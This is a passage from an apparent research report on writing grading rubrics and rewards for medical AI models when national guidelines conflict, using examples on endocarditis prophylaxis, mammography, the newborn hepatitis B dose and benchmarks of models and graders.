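The disagreement about antibiotics before dental work is much more about evidence. NICE advised against them in 2008 because no randomised trial had shown that they prevented endocarditis and they can cause serious reactions. Its economic analysis also counted against them. But Thornhill, Prendergast and colleagues (2026) point out in *Changes in antibiotic prophylaxis prescribing and infective endocarditis admissions* that this analysis assumed the antibiotics didn't work, so its conclusion about cost followed from a judgment about the evidence.

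Estimates of the benefit differ enormously. *A change in the NICE guidelines on antibiotic prophylaxis*, an update from the British Heart Valve Society, lists three observational studies:

| Study | Finding | Antibiotic doses per case prevented |
|---|---|---|
| French community study of people with replacement valves | One case per 10,700 unprotected procedures and per 149,000 protected ones | About 11,500 |
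| British analysis of hospital data, patients at all levels of risk | Estimate given directly | 277 |
| Horstkotte's study of people with replacement valves | 2 cases among 117 unprotected patients, none among 229 protected ones | About 59 |

The first and last figures, calculated from the reported rates, differ by a factor of nearly 200, so panels with the same values could reach opposite conclusions. At the French rates, a randomised trial would need roughly 200,000 procedures on people with replacement valves to have an 80% chance of detecting the effect.

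Researchers have instead looked at what happened after the 2008 guideline. The British analysis in the table estimated that five years later England had 35 more cases a month than the earlier trend predicted. In *Investigation of the impact of the NICE guidelines regarding antibiotic prophylaxis* (2020), Quan, Muller-Pebody and colleagues re-examined English hospital records from 1998 to 2017 using three definitions of a case and several statistical models. Cases rose steeply under every definition. But the most likely date of a change in trend ranged from 2001 to 2015, depending on the definition and model, and smoothed curves showed nothing unusual around 2008. Quan and colleagues also warn that simply comparing trends before and after a date tends to find an effect whenever the underlying trend is curved. *Incidence, Microbiology, and Outcomes in Patients Hospitalized With Infective Endocarditis*,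 a study of Scottish patients, found no significant rise after the 2008 change.

Thornhill and colleagues had a better comparison, because England and Scotland applied the advice differently. Dentists in both countries cut their prescribing by 92%, but Scottish family doctors kept prescribing. From 2018, Scottish guidance told dentists to consider antibiotics for high-risk patients.

| Per million people per year | England | Scotland |
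|---|---|---|
| Preventive antibiotic prescriptions, before 2008 | 2,567 | 1,884 |
| Preventive antibiotic prescriptions, from 2021/22 | 185 | 528 |
| Endocarditis admissions, before 2008 | 26 | 24 |
| Endocarditis admissions, from 2021/22 | 55 | 34 |

Scotland kept more of its prescribing than England and had a smaller rise in admissions. This fits with the antibiotics working, but the gap looks too large for them to explain all of it. Scotland now gives 343 more prescriptions per million people than England and has about 21 fewer admissions per million. If the extra prescriptions explained the whole gap, every 16 or so would prevent a case, a far larger effect than in even the most favourable study in the previous table. Mouth bacteria cause only 35% to 45% of endocarditis, or 19 to 25 of England's 55 admissions per million, so Scotland would have to be preventing nearly all such cases.

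Thornhill and colleagues state that their data don't establish cause. They had no information on which bacteria were responsible, and differences in heart devices, dialysis and hospital coding could also have contributed. Four of the five authors had publicly called for NICE to review its guideline in 2024, so they weren't neutral, but they used complete national data that others can check.

British advice has since changed without a randomised trial. In November 2024 NICE kept the word "routinely" but, for high-risk patients, referred readers to the Scottish guidance, which the UK's chief dental officers have endorsed. According to Thornhill and colleagues, the Scottish programme updated that guidance in April 2026 and now recommends antibiotics for these patients before extractions and oral surgery. This largely removes the contradiction over a tooth extraction in someone with an artificial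 valve. A rubric based on NICE's older wording that deducts points for recommending amoxicillin to that patient would now penalise correct British advice.

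## Who has authority when a country has several guidelines, or none

The local view assumes that a rubric author can find out which guideline is in force where the patient receives care. In England this is usually easy, because NICE and the National Screening Committee have separate jobs. In the United States, several bodies advise on the same question and only some have legal standing. Many poorer countries have no guideline of their own for most conditions.

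### Rival American advice on mammograms

The USPSTF advises women to have a mammogram every two years from age 40. The American Cancer Society, a charity that funds research, gives different advice. Its 2015 guideline lets women aged 40 to 44 choose whether to start, recommends a mammogram every year from 45 to 54, and then allows them to switch to every two years. The American College of Radiology, whose members read the scans, recommends one every year from 40.

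By age 74, a woman would have had 18 mammograms under the USPSTF's advice, about 20 under the Cancer Society's if she started at 45, and 35 under the radiologists'. The first two totals are close, but the advice conflicts at particular ages. At 42, the USPSTF recommends that she have a mammogram, while the Cancer Society leaves the choice to her. At 47, the USPSTF recommends one every two years and the Cancer Society one every year. A criterion that rewards "follows US screening guidelines" therefore leaves the grader to choose which body's guidelines to apply.

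Federal insurance law recognises the USPSTF's grades, not the Cancer Society's guideline. More than 150 million people with private insurance rely on those grades for free preventive care, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Pink ribbons won’t keep mammograms free. Here's what will* (2026). But the law also recognises a separate set of federally supported women's guidelines, which allow mammograms as often as every year, so a woman of 47 who follows the Cancer Society's guideline can usually get her yearly scan free. The law therefore gives a rubric author little help in deciding how often she should be screened.

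### The health secretary's power over the USPSTF

The USPSTF's position has become less secure. In 2025 the Supreme Court confirmed that the health secretary can remove its members at will and block its recommendations before they take effect. The current secretary, Robert F. Kennedy Jr., removed the chair and vice-chair in May 2026 and named eight new members, half the panel, in September, as reported in KSL's *Health Secretary Kennedy adds 8 new members to key health committee*.

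The new members of the USPSTF include a radiologist, a gastroenterologist and cardiologists, whereas earlier panels consisted mostly of primary care doctors. Stein (2026), in *Doctors raise concerns about views and experience of members on federal task force*, reports concern that specialists will recommend more mammograms and colonoscopies than patients need. If they did, the task force's advice could move closer to that of the radiologists without any new trial.

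In November 2026 the US Preventive Services Task Force (USPSTF) held its first meeting on recommendations since March 2025. In *The USPSTF Defended Its Purpose. The Fight Is Around It*, AcademyHealth (2026) thought that members asked the right questions, but reports that some of them complained that health department officials had edited a recommendation on cervical cancer screening. Officials told them that the changes were only editorial. None of the three draft recommendations at the meeting concerned breast cancer, so the 2024 advice on mammograms stands. If a later panel changes that advice, a criterion that cites "USPSTF 2024, grade B" will still be traceable, but the meaning of one that cites only "USPSTF" will change.

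### The dispute over the newborn hepatitis B dose

Hepatitis B is a virus that damages the liver. About 90% of babies who catch it at birth stay infected for life, so American doctors have long given every newborn a first dose of the vaccine. The Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) issues federal vaccine advice, normally based on the recommendations of its Advisory Committee on Immunization Practices (ACIP).

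The dates below come mainly from *HHS Seeks New Vaccine Advisers* (The Defender, 2026) and *Τραμπ και Κένεντι αλλάζουν το πρόγραμμα εμβολίων για παιδιά* (Reporter.gr, a Greek news site). The Defender belongs to Children's Health Defense, which campaigns against vaccine policy and has tried to join the lawsuit.

| Date | Event | Federal advice for a baby whose mother tests negative |
|---|---|---|
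| June 2025 | Kennedy dismisses all 17 members of ACIP and appoints new ones | A dose soon after birth |
| 5 December 2025 | The new committee votes 8–3 to end the universal birth dose, and the CDC adopts the change later that month | Parents decide with a doctor; without a birth dose, wait at least two months |
| January 2026 | The CDC cuts the list of vaccines for all children to 11 | Parents decide with a doctor |
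| 16 March 2026 | A federal judge suspends the January schedule, 13 appointments and all the new committee's votes | A dose soon after birth, while the court order lasts |
| 10 August 2026 | President Trump signs an order declaring a similar list of 11 to be federal policy | The court order still applies, but the president's policy contradicts it |

Supporters of the December vote argued that a recommendation for every baby, regardless of risk, was too broad and discouraged parents from making an informed choice. Doctors who opposed the vote replied that babies of mothers who test negative can still be infected, because a test can miss an infection and a baby can catch the virus from someone else at home.

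The American Academy of Pediatrics (AAP), the main society of American children's doctors, publishes its own schedule and still recommends the dose for every newborn. Health departments in New York, Connecticut and Maryland reaffirmed that advice after the vote. Healthbeat's *Hospitals mum on how they’ll handle new guidance on hepatitis B shots* (2025) reports that two hospital systems cited the AAP in saying they would keep offering the dose. A model that gave parents at those hospitals the CDC's advice that winter would have contradicted what the nurses told them.

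The AAP and other medical groups brought the case that led to the March order. Judge Brian Murphy found that the CDC had changed the schedule without first consulting ACIP, as it was required to do, and that the new committee lacked the balance and expertise the law requires. Siri, a lawyer, writes in *My Perspective on the ACIP Lawsuit*, a commentary hostile to the AAP, that the government appealed only the suspension of the appointments. If so, the schedule and the votes would stay suspended even if the government won.

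That may be too simple. The judge suspended the votes on the ground that the committee was improperly appointed, so if the appeals court restores the appointments, the government could ask for the votes to be restored too. Law360's *1st Circ. Sees Gaps In Order Halting RFK's Vaccine Advisers* reports that the judges at the hearing seemed doubtful about this part of the order, and that one couldn't tell what authority it rested on. According to the latest reports, the appeal is still pending, ACIP hasn't met since December 2025, and the health department is looking for new members.

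### The test of America.gov

On 29 September 2026, the White House launched America.gov, a chatbot advertised as answering only from official government sources. Gounder asked it 37 questions for CBS News and published the results the next day in *I tested America.gov, the government's AI chatbot, on health questions*. The chatbot chose between official sources by using the most recent one, so it gave parents advice on the newborn hepatitis B dose that a court had suspended six months earlier.

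The chatbot made this error even though every step was reasonable. It relied on a current, official page and didn't invent anything. A developer who told a language model to write rubric criteria from the newest government page would get the same error. Answers that recommended the dose at birth would lose points, and training on those criteria would teach a medical AI to give the suspended advice.

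Gounder's test was done by one doctor at one point in time, and the system may have changed since. The Straits Times' *US government's new AI chatbot pulls back from debunking Trump* reports that AFP found America.gov answered a question about fraud in the 2020 election on its first day and refused the same question on its second. Gounder's test also doesn't show how other chatbots choose between guidelines. Ross (2026), in *CHIBE tested ChatGPT on measles vaccine questions*, found that ChatGPT cited the CDC's two-dose schedule in an informal trial that October, but the AAP also recommends two doses, so ChatGPT didn't have to choose between them.

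### Four tie-breaking rules

A rubric author could adopt a fixed rule for choosing between bodies. Suppose that a mother in Ohio who has tested negative for hepatitis B asks, in October 2026, whether her baby needs the vaccine before they leave hospital. Four plausible rules give these results:

| Rule | Source it selects | Answer to the mother |
|---|---|---|
| Legal status | The CDC's earlier recommendation, which the court order restored | Yes |
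| Most recent official source | The August executive order | She should decide with her doctor |
| Best method, by AGREE II | Probably the AAP | Probably yes |
| Agreement among several bodies | Depends on which bodies count | Yes or no |

**Legal status** gives a definite answer, but it could change the day the appeals court rules. Someone would have to follow the case and understand which parts of the order are under appeal. Legal status also gave the opposite answer between December and March, although the evidence on newborns hadn't changed. Relying on it does at least prevent the mistake of treating the August order as having reversed the court's order. Lyons-Weiler (2026), in *White House Answers the ACIP Injunction*, supports the August order but concedes that a president can't reverse a federal court's order by signing another document.

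Choosing the **most recent** guideline works well within one body, where it correctly replaces the 2017 American blood pressure guideline with the 2025 edition. This rule fails when the newest document comes from a different authority, or when a court has suspended it. The text of the August order, which the newsletter therandomarchivist reposted in *New U.S. "Gold Standard Childhood Vaccine Recommendations"*, lists hepatitis B among vaccines for high-risk groups and for individual decisions. It is the newest statement of federal policy, but no guideline panel wrote it. A recent date on a web page may also reflect a lawsuit rather than a review of the evidence. Hoffman (2026), a law review article, describes how the CDC removed thousands of pages from its website and restored some only under a court order.

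**AGREE II** is the standard instrument for judging how well a panel developed a guideline. At least two appraisers, and preferably four, rate 23 items from 1 to 7. The items fall into six domains: scope and purpose, involvement of the people concerned, rigour of development, clarity, applicability, and editorial independence. Each domain gets its own score:

$$\text{domain score} = \frac{\text{points given} - \text{lowest possible}}{\text{highest possible} - \text{lowest possible}}$$

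Rigour has eight items, so four appraisers can give between 32 and 224 points. If they gave 176, the score would be (176 − 32) / (224 − 32), or 75%.

The December recommendation would probably lose points for involvement, given what the judge found about the members' expertise. The AAP's might lose some for editorial independence, because the AAP accepts money from vaccine manufacturers. AGREE II doesn't specify how to weigh the domains against each other, or what score is good enough. It also rates a guideline as a whole, so a careful guideline can score highly and still contain one badly supported recommendation. Two careful panels that weigh harms differently could both score 90%.

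**Agreement among several bodies** depends on which bodies are counted, though it seems the safest rule to follow. WHO, the AAP and the three state health departments recommend a dose of hepatitis B vaccine for every newborn within 24 hours. Britain gives the birth dose only to babies at higher risk and starts routine vaccination at eight weeks, while Denmark doesn't vaccinate all babies against hepatitis B at any age. The August order relies on agreement too, adopting the vaccines that every country in a chosen set of "peer" countries recommends. Counting bodies also treats them as independent when one may have copied another.

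A rubric author should settle on a rule before seeing which answer it gives, and test it on several disputes. Otherwise she is choosing the answer, and because three of the rules can support the birth dose, she could pick whichever is easiest to defend. A rule combining legal status with recency would have avoided the America.gov error, because it takes the newest edition from the responsible body unless a court has suspended it. This dispute is so unstable that she would also need to set a date on which the criterion expires.

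### Official bodies and professional societies

The first argument for deferring to official bodies is that they are accountable. Voters can replace the government that appoints them, and courts can make them follow the law, as the March order shows. Voters have no such control over the AAP's committees. Official recommendations also have practical effects that a society's don't, because insurers' duties and, in some states, pharmacists' powers depend on them. Societies also have their own interests. *Lawyers for RFK Jr. Ask Court to Allow CDC Vaccine Advisers*, an article in The Defender, says the AAP takes money from Pfizer, Moderna, Merck and Sanofi. In it, a lawyer for Children's Health Defense objects to giving such an organisation control over federal policy. Radiologists earn money from the scans they recommend. A developer who preferred societies whenever she distrusted the government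 would be making a political decision for millions of users.

One argument for following professional societies is that their advice doesn't normally change after an election. If a developer always deferred to the government, a new minister could change her model's medical advice. WXXI News' *Trump and RFK Jr. try again to upend vaccines for kids* (2026) reports that when the August order appeared, the AAP's president, Andrew Racine, said the science of vaccines had not changed. Societies' members also treat the patients concerned. Official bodies, meanwhile, can lose the capacity to give advice. The CDC has lost about 30% of its staff, and its scientists waited more than a month for a reply about a proposed measles alert, according to AP. Official bodies are also no longer clearly freer of conflicts of interest, because all 16 members of the USPSTF now serve under waivers of the conflict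 rules.

The choice matters less if the rubric separates two questions that patients tend to ask together. The official position alone determines whether the mother's insurer has to pay for the vaccine. But it is one source among several on whether the vaccine would benefit her baby, and there the AAP's reasons deserve as much attention as the CDC's.

### Countries without a guideline of their own

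A rich country can also lack a guideline. The United States has issued no recommendation on Moderna's new flu vaccine, which regulators approved in August 2026 for people aged 50 and over, because ACIP has been unable to meet. UA.News' *US vaccine recommendations stalled after ACIP changes blocked* describes a 63-year-old man with asthma whose doctor advised him to get the vaccine. His insurer wouldn't cover it because ACIP hadn't recommended it. There is no federal guideline to cite in a rubric for his question, but that is no reason to deduct points from an answer that supports his doctor's advice.

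In poorer countries, gaps in national guidance are usually permanent. Many health ministries publish a single book of standard treatments for common conditions. For anything else, clinicians rely on WHO guidelines, the manuals of Médecins Sans Frontières (a medical charity), a foreign society's guideline, or what they learned in training. A doctor who trained in London may follow NICE guidelines in a hospital that can't perform many of the tests they recommend.

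Ministries can avoid this by adapting a guideline formally. Under one widely used method, GRADE-ADOLOPMENT, a local panel starts from an existing review of the evidence instead of repeating the search for trials. It checks whether local conditions, such as baseline risk, cost, staff and drug supply, would change the conclusion, then decides whether to adopt each recommendation, adapt it or write a new one. For example, it might keep WHO's threshold of 140/90 for blood pressure drugs but replace the choice of drug classes with one combination pill that rural clinics can stock.

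The American schedule of January 2026, which the administration modelled on Denmark's, shows what can go wrong when officials skip this step. According to Techdirt, a Danish official pointed out that Denmark has free health care for everyone and fewer serious cases of the diseases it doesn't vaccinate against. José Romero, a member of the AAP's committee on infectious diseases, similarly argued that American children face different diseases in a different health system. Denmark's choices may be right for Denmark, but American officials needed to show that the conditions behind them also held in the United States.

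If a country has no guideline, a rubric author can usually start from WHO guidance and reward an answer for saying that it relies on that guidance. A criterion could give points for "bases the advice on WHO guidance and checks that the drug is available locally" and deduct points for presenting an American threshold as the country's own.

### Travellers and remote consultations

"Where the patient receives care" is ambiguous when the patient and the doctor are in different places. American states generally treat a video consultation as taking place where the patient is, so a Californian doctor needs permission to treat someone in Texas. European Union law on cross-border care treats it as taking place where the doctor is established. If a patient in Spain consults a doctor in Germany by video, German rules on care apply, even though a Spanish pharmacy will fill the prescription and a Spanish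 hospital will treat any complications.

A chatbot has no place of establishment in this sense, so the patient's location is the better guide for anything she has to do immediately, such as calling an ambulance or buying a drug. For long-term treatment, a model should follow the guideline the patient's own doctor will use. If the man from Leeds with a reading of 134/84 spends two weeks in Boston, the trip doesn't give him a disease, though the model could mention that an American doctor might describe his reading differently.

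For a trip to Delhi, the CDC recommends tablets to prevent malaria, while British experts advise most travellers only to avoid mosquito bites. India's guidelines for its residents don't cover whether visitors should take the tablets. A rubric author could accept the advice of the country where the traveller lives and will see a doctor before leaving. Two friends taking the same trip would then get different advice if one lives in New York and the other in London.

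## Whether models and graders can apply the guideline they are told to follow

Once a developer has chosen a guideline for a patient, the model in training has to learn what the guideline recommends, and the grader has to recognise an answer that follows it. Researchers have tested the first ability much more than the second, and mostly in finished models. Their results still matter for a reward because they show where training would start. Graders are also language models, so they probably have many of the same gaps in their knowledge.

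### Naming a guideline and supplying its text

The three models that Bazerbachi and colleagues tested gave the American answer to 27 of 30 imaging questions by default. The team also tested whether naming a guideline would change the answer. Each question described a fictitious patient for whom an American society and a French, British, Canadian or European one disagreed about, for example, whether to order a scan, which kind or how soon. The team asked each model about every patient twice, once naming the American guideline and once naming the other. They then repeated the questions with web search, and again with the full guideline attached as a PDF. A neuroradiologist and a trainee checked the answers.

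| Help given to the model | Guideline it had to follow | DeepSeek R1 | GPT-o3 | Mistral Large |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Name only | American | 26 of 30 | 23 | 24 |
| Name only | Other | 9 | 11 | 9 |
| Name and web search | American | 24 | 27 | 25 |
| Name and web search | Other | 15 | 24 | 19 |
| Name and full text | American | 28 | 30 | 28 |
| Name and full text | Other | 26 | 27 | 24 |

Naming the other guideline helped. The models matched it at most 3 times in 30 without the name and 9 to 11 times with it, but they still got about two-thirds of these questions wrong. The same models did well once they had the text, so the main problem seems to be failure to recall what the guideline recommended, rather than a bias toward American practice.

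The size of the improvement is less certain. The team ran the name-only test through the companies' programming interfaces but ran the other two tests on their public websites, where hidden instructions or a different model version could have affected the answers. The abstract also reports accuracy above 90% for all three models with the text attached, but the paper's counts for both kinds of guideline combined give exactly 90% for DeepSeek and 87% for Mistral.

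MedGemma 1.5, a small model that Google adapted for medicine, did much worse. It has 4 billion parameters, compared with 671 billion for DeepSeek R1. When the question named a non-American guideline in English, the model answered correctly once in 30 attempts, against 15 times for American guidelines. Many of the training experiments described earlier used models of 7 to 14 billion parameters, so a developer who trains a model of that size on local guidelines may be starting from very low accuracy.

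Bazerbachi and colleagues think the American default comes mainly from models' training text. They cite an analysis of 77 lung cancer guidelines in which American research made up 30.6% of the citations. No other country's research reached 15%, even in that country's own guidelines. They also suspect that many of the people who rate answers during training judge them by American rules. Their explanation is an informed guess because developers keep training data confidential, but it would explain why models from France and China share the default.

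### The same patient in two countries

The imaging study's three main models date from 2024 and 2025, and its field, neuroradiology, has unusually many conflicting guidelines. Bergamaschi and colleagues tested newer models across a much wider range of medicine. They used the American and International editions of BMJ Best Practice, the reference work discussed earlier as a possible single standard.

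The test was built with Gemini 3.8 Flash, which first compared the two editions of 82 topics and listed the differences that would change a clinician's decision. It ignored differences in units and in names for the same drug, such as acetaminophen and paracetamol. In a second pass, it rechecked both texts and discarded any difference that didn't hold up, for instance because another section of one edition gave the other edition's advice. For each remaining difference, it invented a patient whose treatment would depend on it, and placed that patient once in the United States and once in a country such as the United Kingdom. Each version has its own reference answer, which specifies what to do and which alternative from the other edition to avoid. The process produced 731 pairs of cases.

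One pair concerns a 46-year-old woman with type 2 diabetes and a ten-year cardiovascular risk of 4.5%. The American edition recommends a statin, a drug that lowers cholesterol, for people with type 2 diabetes aged 40 to 75, regardless of their calculated risk. The International edition follows NICE and recommends offering one routinely only when that risk is at least 10%. Advising her to start a statin is therefore correct only under the American edition.

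Seven Gemini models, all from the smaller Flash and Flash Lite lines, answered every question five times. The prompt specified the country but not a guideline. The table shows the average share of answers that earned the top mark on a four-point scale. The figures in the first two rows are calculated from the averages and differences reported by Bergamaschi and colleagues.

| Help given to the model | American version | International version | Gap |
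|---|---|---|---|
| Country only | 69.2% | 58.1% | 11.1 points |
| Country and web search | 68.8% | 62.3% | 6.5 points |
| Country and the matching edition | 82.4% | 77.0% | 5.4 points |

Even with the country established, the models did not always follow its guidelines. In some International cases, they used British terms, such as sending the patient to hospital through 999 or giving Hartmann's solution (lactated Ringer's in the US), but still applied American clinical criteria. Rubric authors should be careful with a criterion such as "adapts the answer to the UK", because British vocabulary alone might satisfy it, and training on it could then leave American thresholds in place.

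Web search raised the International score by 4.2 points and slightly lowered the American one. Bergamaschi and colleagues note that a single round of searching can miss a recent revision or return American and outdated pages. GPT-o3 gained far more from searching in the imaging study, where the question named the guideline. The name may have made the search more specific, but the models and questions also differed between the studies.

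Supplying the matching edition raised the International score by 18.9 points. It also raised the American score by about 13 points. Much of the benefit was therefore unrelated to the country. Even with the matching edition, almost a quarter of the International answers did not get the top mark.

The length of the text is probably part of the reason, since one topic covers many groups of patients. On a separate set of 3,200 American scenarios, Gemini 3.8 Flash scored 92.4% with the full topic and 96.2% with only a condensed version of the relevant section. In one case of suspected late Lyme disease, the guideline called for a confirmatory test for only one type of antibody. The model ordered only that test when given the condensed section, but with the full topic it added a test for a second antibody, which the guideline excluded. Condensed sections might also narrow the gap further on the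 regional pairs, but Bergamaschi and colleagues report no results for this.

Every model scored lower with the wrong edition than with no text at all, whether the team supplied the American text for an International patient or the reverse. Outdated editions had the same effect in a separate set of 630 scenarios about recently revised advice. A hospital that attaches an old or foreign guideline to every question could therefore get worse answers than one that attaches nothing.

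The 11.1-point gap doesn't measure how well models follow NICE or any other national body, because the International edition draws partly on American guidelines. Each pair depends on a real difference between the editions, but the rest of the International reference answer may repeat American advice, which a model with an American default would get right. A reference based entirely on another country's guidelines might therefore show a larger gap. Gemini models also wrote the scenarios, answered them and graded the answers, and no specialist checked each one. The direction of the gap is more reliable than its size, since all seven models scored higher on the American versions.

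### Whether models know where a recommendation comes from

Some criteria, such as those in the sample disclosure rubric, require a model to attribute each position to the right body. CPGBench, the benchmark introduced in *A Decade-Scale Benchmark Evaluating LLMs' Clinical Practice Guidelines Detection and Adherence*, gives some idea of how hard this is. It pairs each of its 32,155 recommendations with a doctor-patient conversation. In one test, the model reads the whole conversation, identifies the recommendation and names the guideline it came from. In the other, the conversation stops just before the doctor gives the advice, and the model writes the next reply.

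The eight models tested, released between April 2024 and August 2025, identified 71% to 90% of the recommendations but named the right guideline for only 4% to 30%. When they wrote the reply themselves, they included the recommendation 22% to 63% of the time. GPT-5 was best at both naming guidelines and giving the recommendation.

Most models were better at naming guidelines from Britain, the United States and WHO than those from elsewhere. No model got more than 60% of the titles right for any country or organisation, and four of the eight never correctly named a guideline from a small European society for digestive disorders. GPT-5 did better than the DeepSeek and Qwen models on guidelines from most sources, but not on those from mainland China. Where a company is based may therefore affect which guidelines its models can name. DeepSeek's default to American guidelines in the imaging study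 is compatible with this, because that study included no Chinese guidelines.

Given these results, a disclosure criterion shouldn't require a guideline's exact title. Naming the issuing body and its threshold ("NICE, 140/90") is probably easier for a model and more useful to a patient.

CPGBench can't show whether a model would follow a Canadian guideline when an American one conflicts with it, because many recommendations are the same everywhere. Its developers noticed that GPT-4o sometimes followed guidelines published after its release, and read 20 such cases to find out why. Some of the new guidelines repeated old advice, such as a yearly flu vaccine for everyone from six months of age. A model can therefore score well on a country's guidelines without having learned them. Testing whether a model has learned them requires questions on which that country's advice differs from the model's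 default, as in the imaging study and the BMJ pairs.

### How far graders agree with physicians

Bergamaschi and colleagues also used Gemini 3.8 Flash as their grader. On 200 answers, it gave exactly the same mark as a physician 89% of the time. That figure probably overstates how well the grader performs, for three reasons. The team had adjusted the grader's instructions using the same 200 answers. The physicians marked each answer by confirming or correcting the mark from an earlier version of the grader. And they gave 158 of the 200 answers the top mark, so a grader that gave every answer the top mark would have agreed with them 79% of the time.

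Cohen's kappa, a measure of agreement that allows for chance, is about 0.67 when calculated from the published counts, on a scale where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement. The grader was too lenient more often than too strict. It gave the top mark to 13 of the 42 answers that the physicians marked down, and marked down 8 of the 158 that they considered fully acceptable.

If a developer used "top mark or not" as a reward, the false positive rate would be 31% and the false negative rate 5%. Under the formula for random errors given earlier, the useful signal would shrink to

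$$J = 1 - 0.31 - 0.05 = 0.64$$

The real effect could be worse, because a grader's mistakes about guidelines are unlikely to be random.

All 200 answers concerned scenarios from the American edition. Nobody checked the grader against physicians on the 731 regional pairs, and Bergamaschi and colleagues acknowledge that this check is needed. Answers written with the wrong edition in view scored much lower, which is some indirect evidence that the grader can tell the editions apart. But this doesn't show how it handles an answer that is nearly right, such as one that gives the local drug at the American dose.

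The grader's instructions could make a local rubric easier or harder to apply. The grader must not override the thresholds in the reference answer with outside opinions. This is a sensible precaution, since some graders in the experiments described earlier did badly when a reference contradicted their prior knowledge. But the grader must also overlook small differences in follow-up intervals and doses, and must not penalise an answer for leaving out routine cancer screening. This is reasonable when judging whether a plan is safe, but national guidelines often differ in these ways. A lenient grader might accept a mammogram every two years where the local programme offers one every three. For the regional pairs, the team added the specific difference and a checklist to the grader's prompt, which should reduce this risk.

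CPGBench used GPT-4o as its grader and compared the model's grades with those of clinicians and medical students on 600 answers for each test. Agreement (kappa) was 0.84 for identifying recommendations, 0.62 for naming guidelines and 0.70 for giving the recommendation. The human raters could award half a mark for a partial match, but GPT-4o could only pass or fail an answer, and the kappas leave out every answer that got half a mark. This excluded about 44% of the answers in the test of giving the recommendation. GPT-4o failed 57% of these partial matches and passed 43%.

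In one case, the grader accepted a loose match. NICE recommends the drug tebentafusp for an advanced eye cancer. GPT-4o's reply mentioned only that newer treatments such as immunotherapy might be an option, but the grader counted this as following NICE because tebentafusp is a form of immunotherapy.

The published kappas combine all the countries, so they don't show whether the grader was less reliable on guidelines from outside the United States. The Japanese adaptation of HealthBench, described earlier, includes the best test so far of a grader on non-American criteria, but that test covered only criteria already adapted to Japan.

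A more direct test would be to grade the same answer twice, once against each reference. An answer that tells the 46-year-old woman to start a statin should pass with the American reference and fail with the International one. If it passes both times, the grader is ignoring the difference. The BMJ pairs would suit this test well, but the publisher's licence doesn't currently allow the team to release them, so other developers would have to build their own.

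### Why a criterion should state its guideline, year and threshold

The man with a blood pressure of 134/84 lives in Leeds and asks whether he has hypertension. A rubric author could write the same criterion in three ways:

| Criterion | What the grader has to know | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Classifies his blood pressure correctly | Which guideline applies, and its threshold | The grader may use the American definition |
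| Follows NICE on whether he has hypertension | NICE's threshold | The grader may recognise the name but misremember the threshold |
| Tells him he does not have hypertension, because 134/84 is below the clinic threshold of 140/90 (NICE NG136, as updated in February 2026) | Nothing beyond the criterion | Someone has to revise it if NICE changes the threshold |

The second version depends on the kind of recall that failed in the imaging study, even though it looks precise. Models given only the name of a non-American guideline applied it correctly about a third of the time, and nobody has shown that graders do better. The third version only requires the grader to compare the answer with the criterion.

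The criterion should state the conclusion for this patient as well as the 140/90 threshold. Otherwise a careless grader could give the points to an answer that mentions 140/90 but still tells him he has hypertension.

Including the guideline's name and year in a criterion mostly helps the people who maintain the rubric. One of Bergamaschi and colleagues' scenarios about revised advice describes a 57-year-old American man with stage 1 hypertension and a ten-year risk of 8.4% on the PREVENT calculator. The previous American guidance set the cut-off for drug treatment at 10%, so his doctor would have recommended lifestyle changes alone. The 2025 guideline lowers the cut-off to 7.5%, so she should also prescribe a drug. If the criterion reads only "no drug yet, according to the ACC/AHA", a reviewer can't tell whether it is a mistake or was correct when it was written. If criteria are dated, the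 reviewer can find and check every one based on the older edition.

### What to supply as text and what to teach through the reward

Thresholds, doses and starting ages are easier to give a model when it answers than to teach it in training. When NICE revises a guideline, a developer can replace one document, whereas a model that has learned the old threshold needs more training. Supplying the text also works well with existing models. It raised DeepSeek's correct answers on the non-American imaging guidelines from 9 to 26.

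Before a model or grader can apply a guideline, a person or system has to find the right text. In the study by Bergamaschi and colleagues, Gemini 3.8 Flash could choose up to five topics from a list of 354. It picked the right one in 97% of the cases about treatment, but in only 56% of those where the diagnosis was still open. All 354 topics came from the American edition. If the list had also contained British, Japanese and Brazilian versions of each topic, the model would also have had to choose the right country. When the patient's country is unknown, there is no single right version to supply.

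The reward is therefore better suited to teaching a model how to use guidelines. It can encourage the model to follow the supplied text when that text contradicts what the model learned in training, to apply the part that fits the patient, and to notice when no country is specified.

One way to do this would be to use the same patient with different guidelines. The rubric would reward telling the man at 134/84 that he doesn't have hypertension if the prompt contains NICE's threshold, and that he has stage 1 hypertension if it contains the American one. The two rubrics would no longer contradict each other as they did in the worked example, because the prompt includes the guideline to apply. Neither Bazerbachi and colleagues nor Bergamaschi and colleagues trained a model this way. Bazerbachi and colleagues suggest using pairs of answers to train a model to prefer a correct local protocol over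 an American one, but they didn't test this related method.

Including the text would also let GRPO learn from more prompts, since it learns only from those on which the sampled answers earn different rewards. Suppose each answer has a one in ten chance of giving the local advice without the text. In a group of eight, the chance that none does is 0.9⁸, or 43%, and the model would learn nothing about the local advice from those groups. The true share may be higher, because the American preference in the imaging study was consistent when the team repeated the questions a day later. On some questions, the models may almost never give the local answer without the text.

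Models already do worse when given the wrong edition of a guideline, and rewarding them for always agreeing with the supplied document would reinforce their tendency to follow it even when it doesn't apply. A developer could reduce this risk by including deliberate mismatches, such as a patient in Leeds with the American guideline attached, or a current question with a 2017 edition. The rubric for these cases would give points for pointing out the mismatch and deduct points for applying the document anyway. It would have to state that the mismatch is intentional, because a grader that assumed the attached guideline was the right one would penalise an answer that correctly questioned it.
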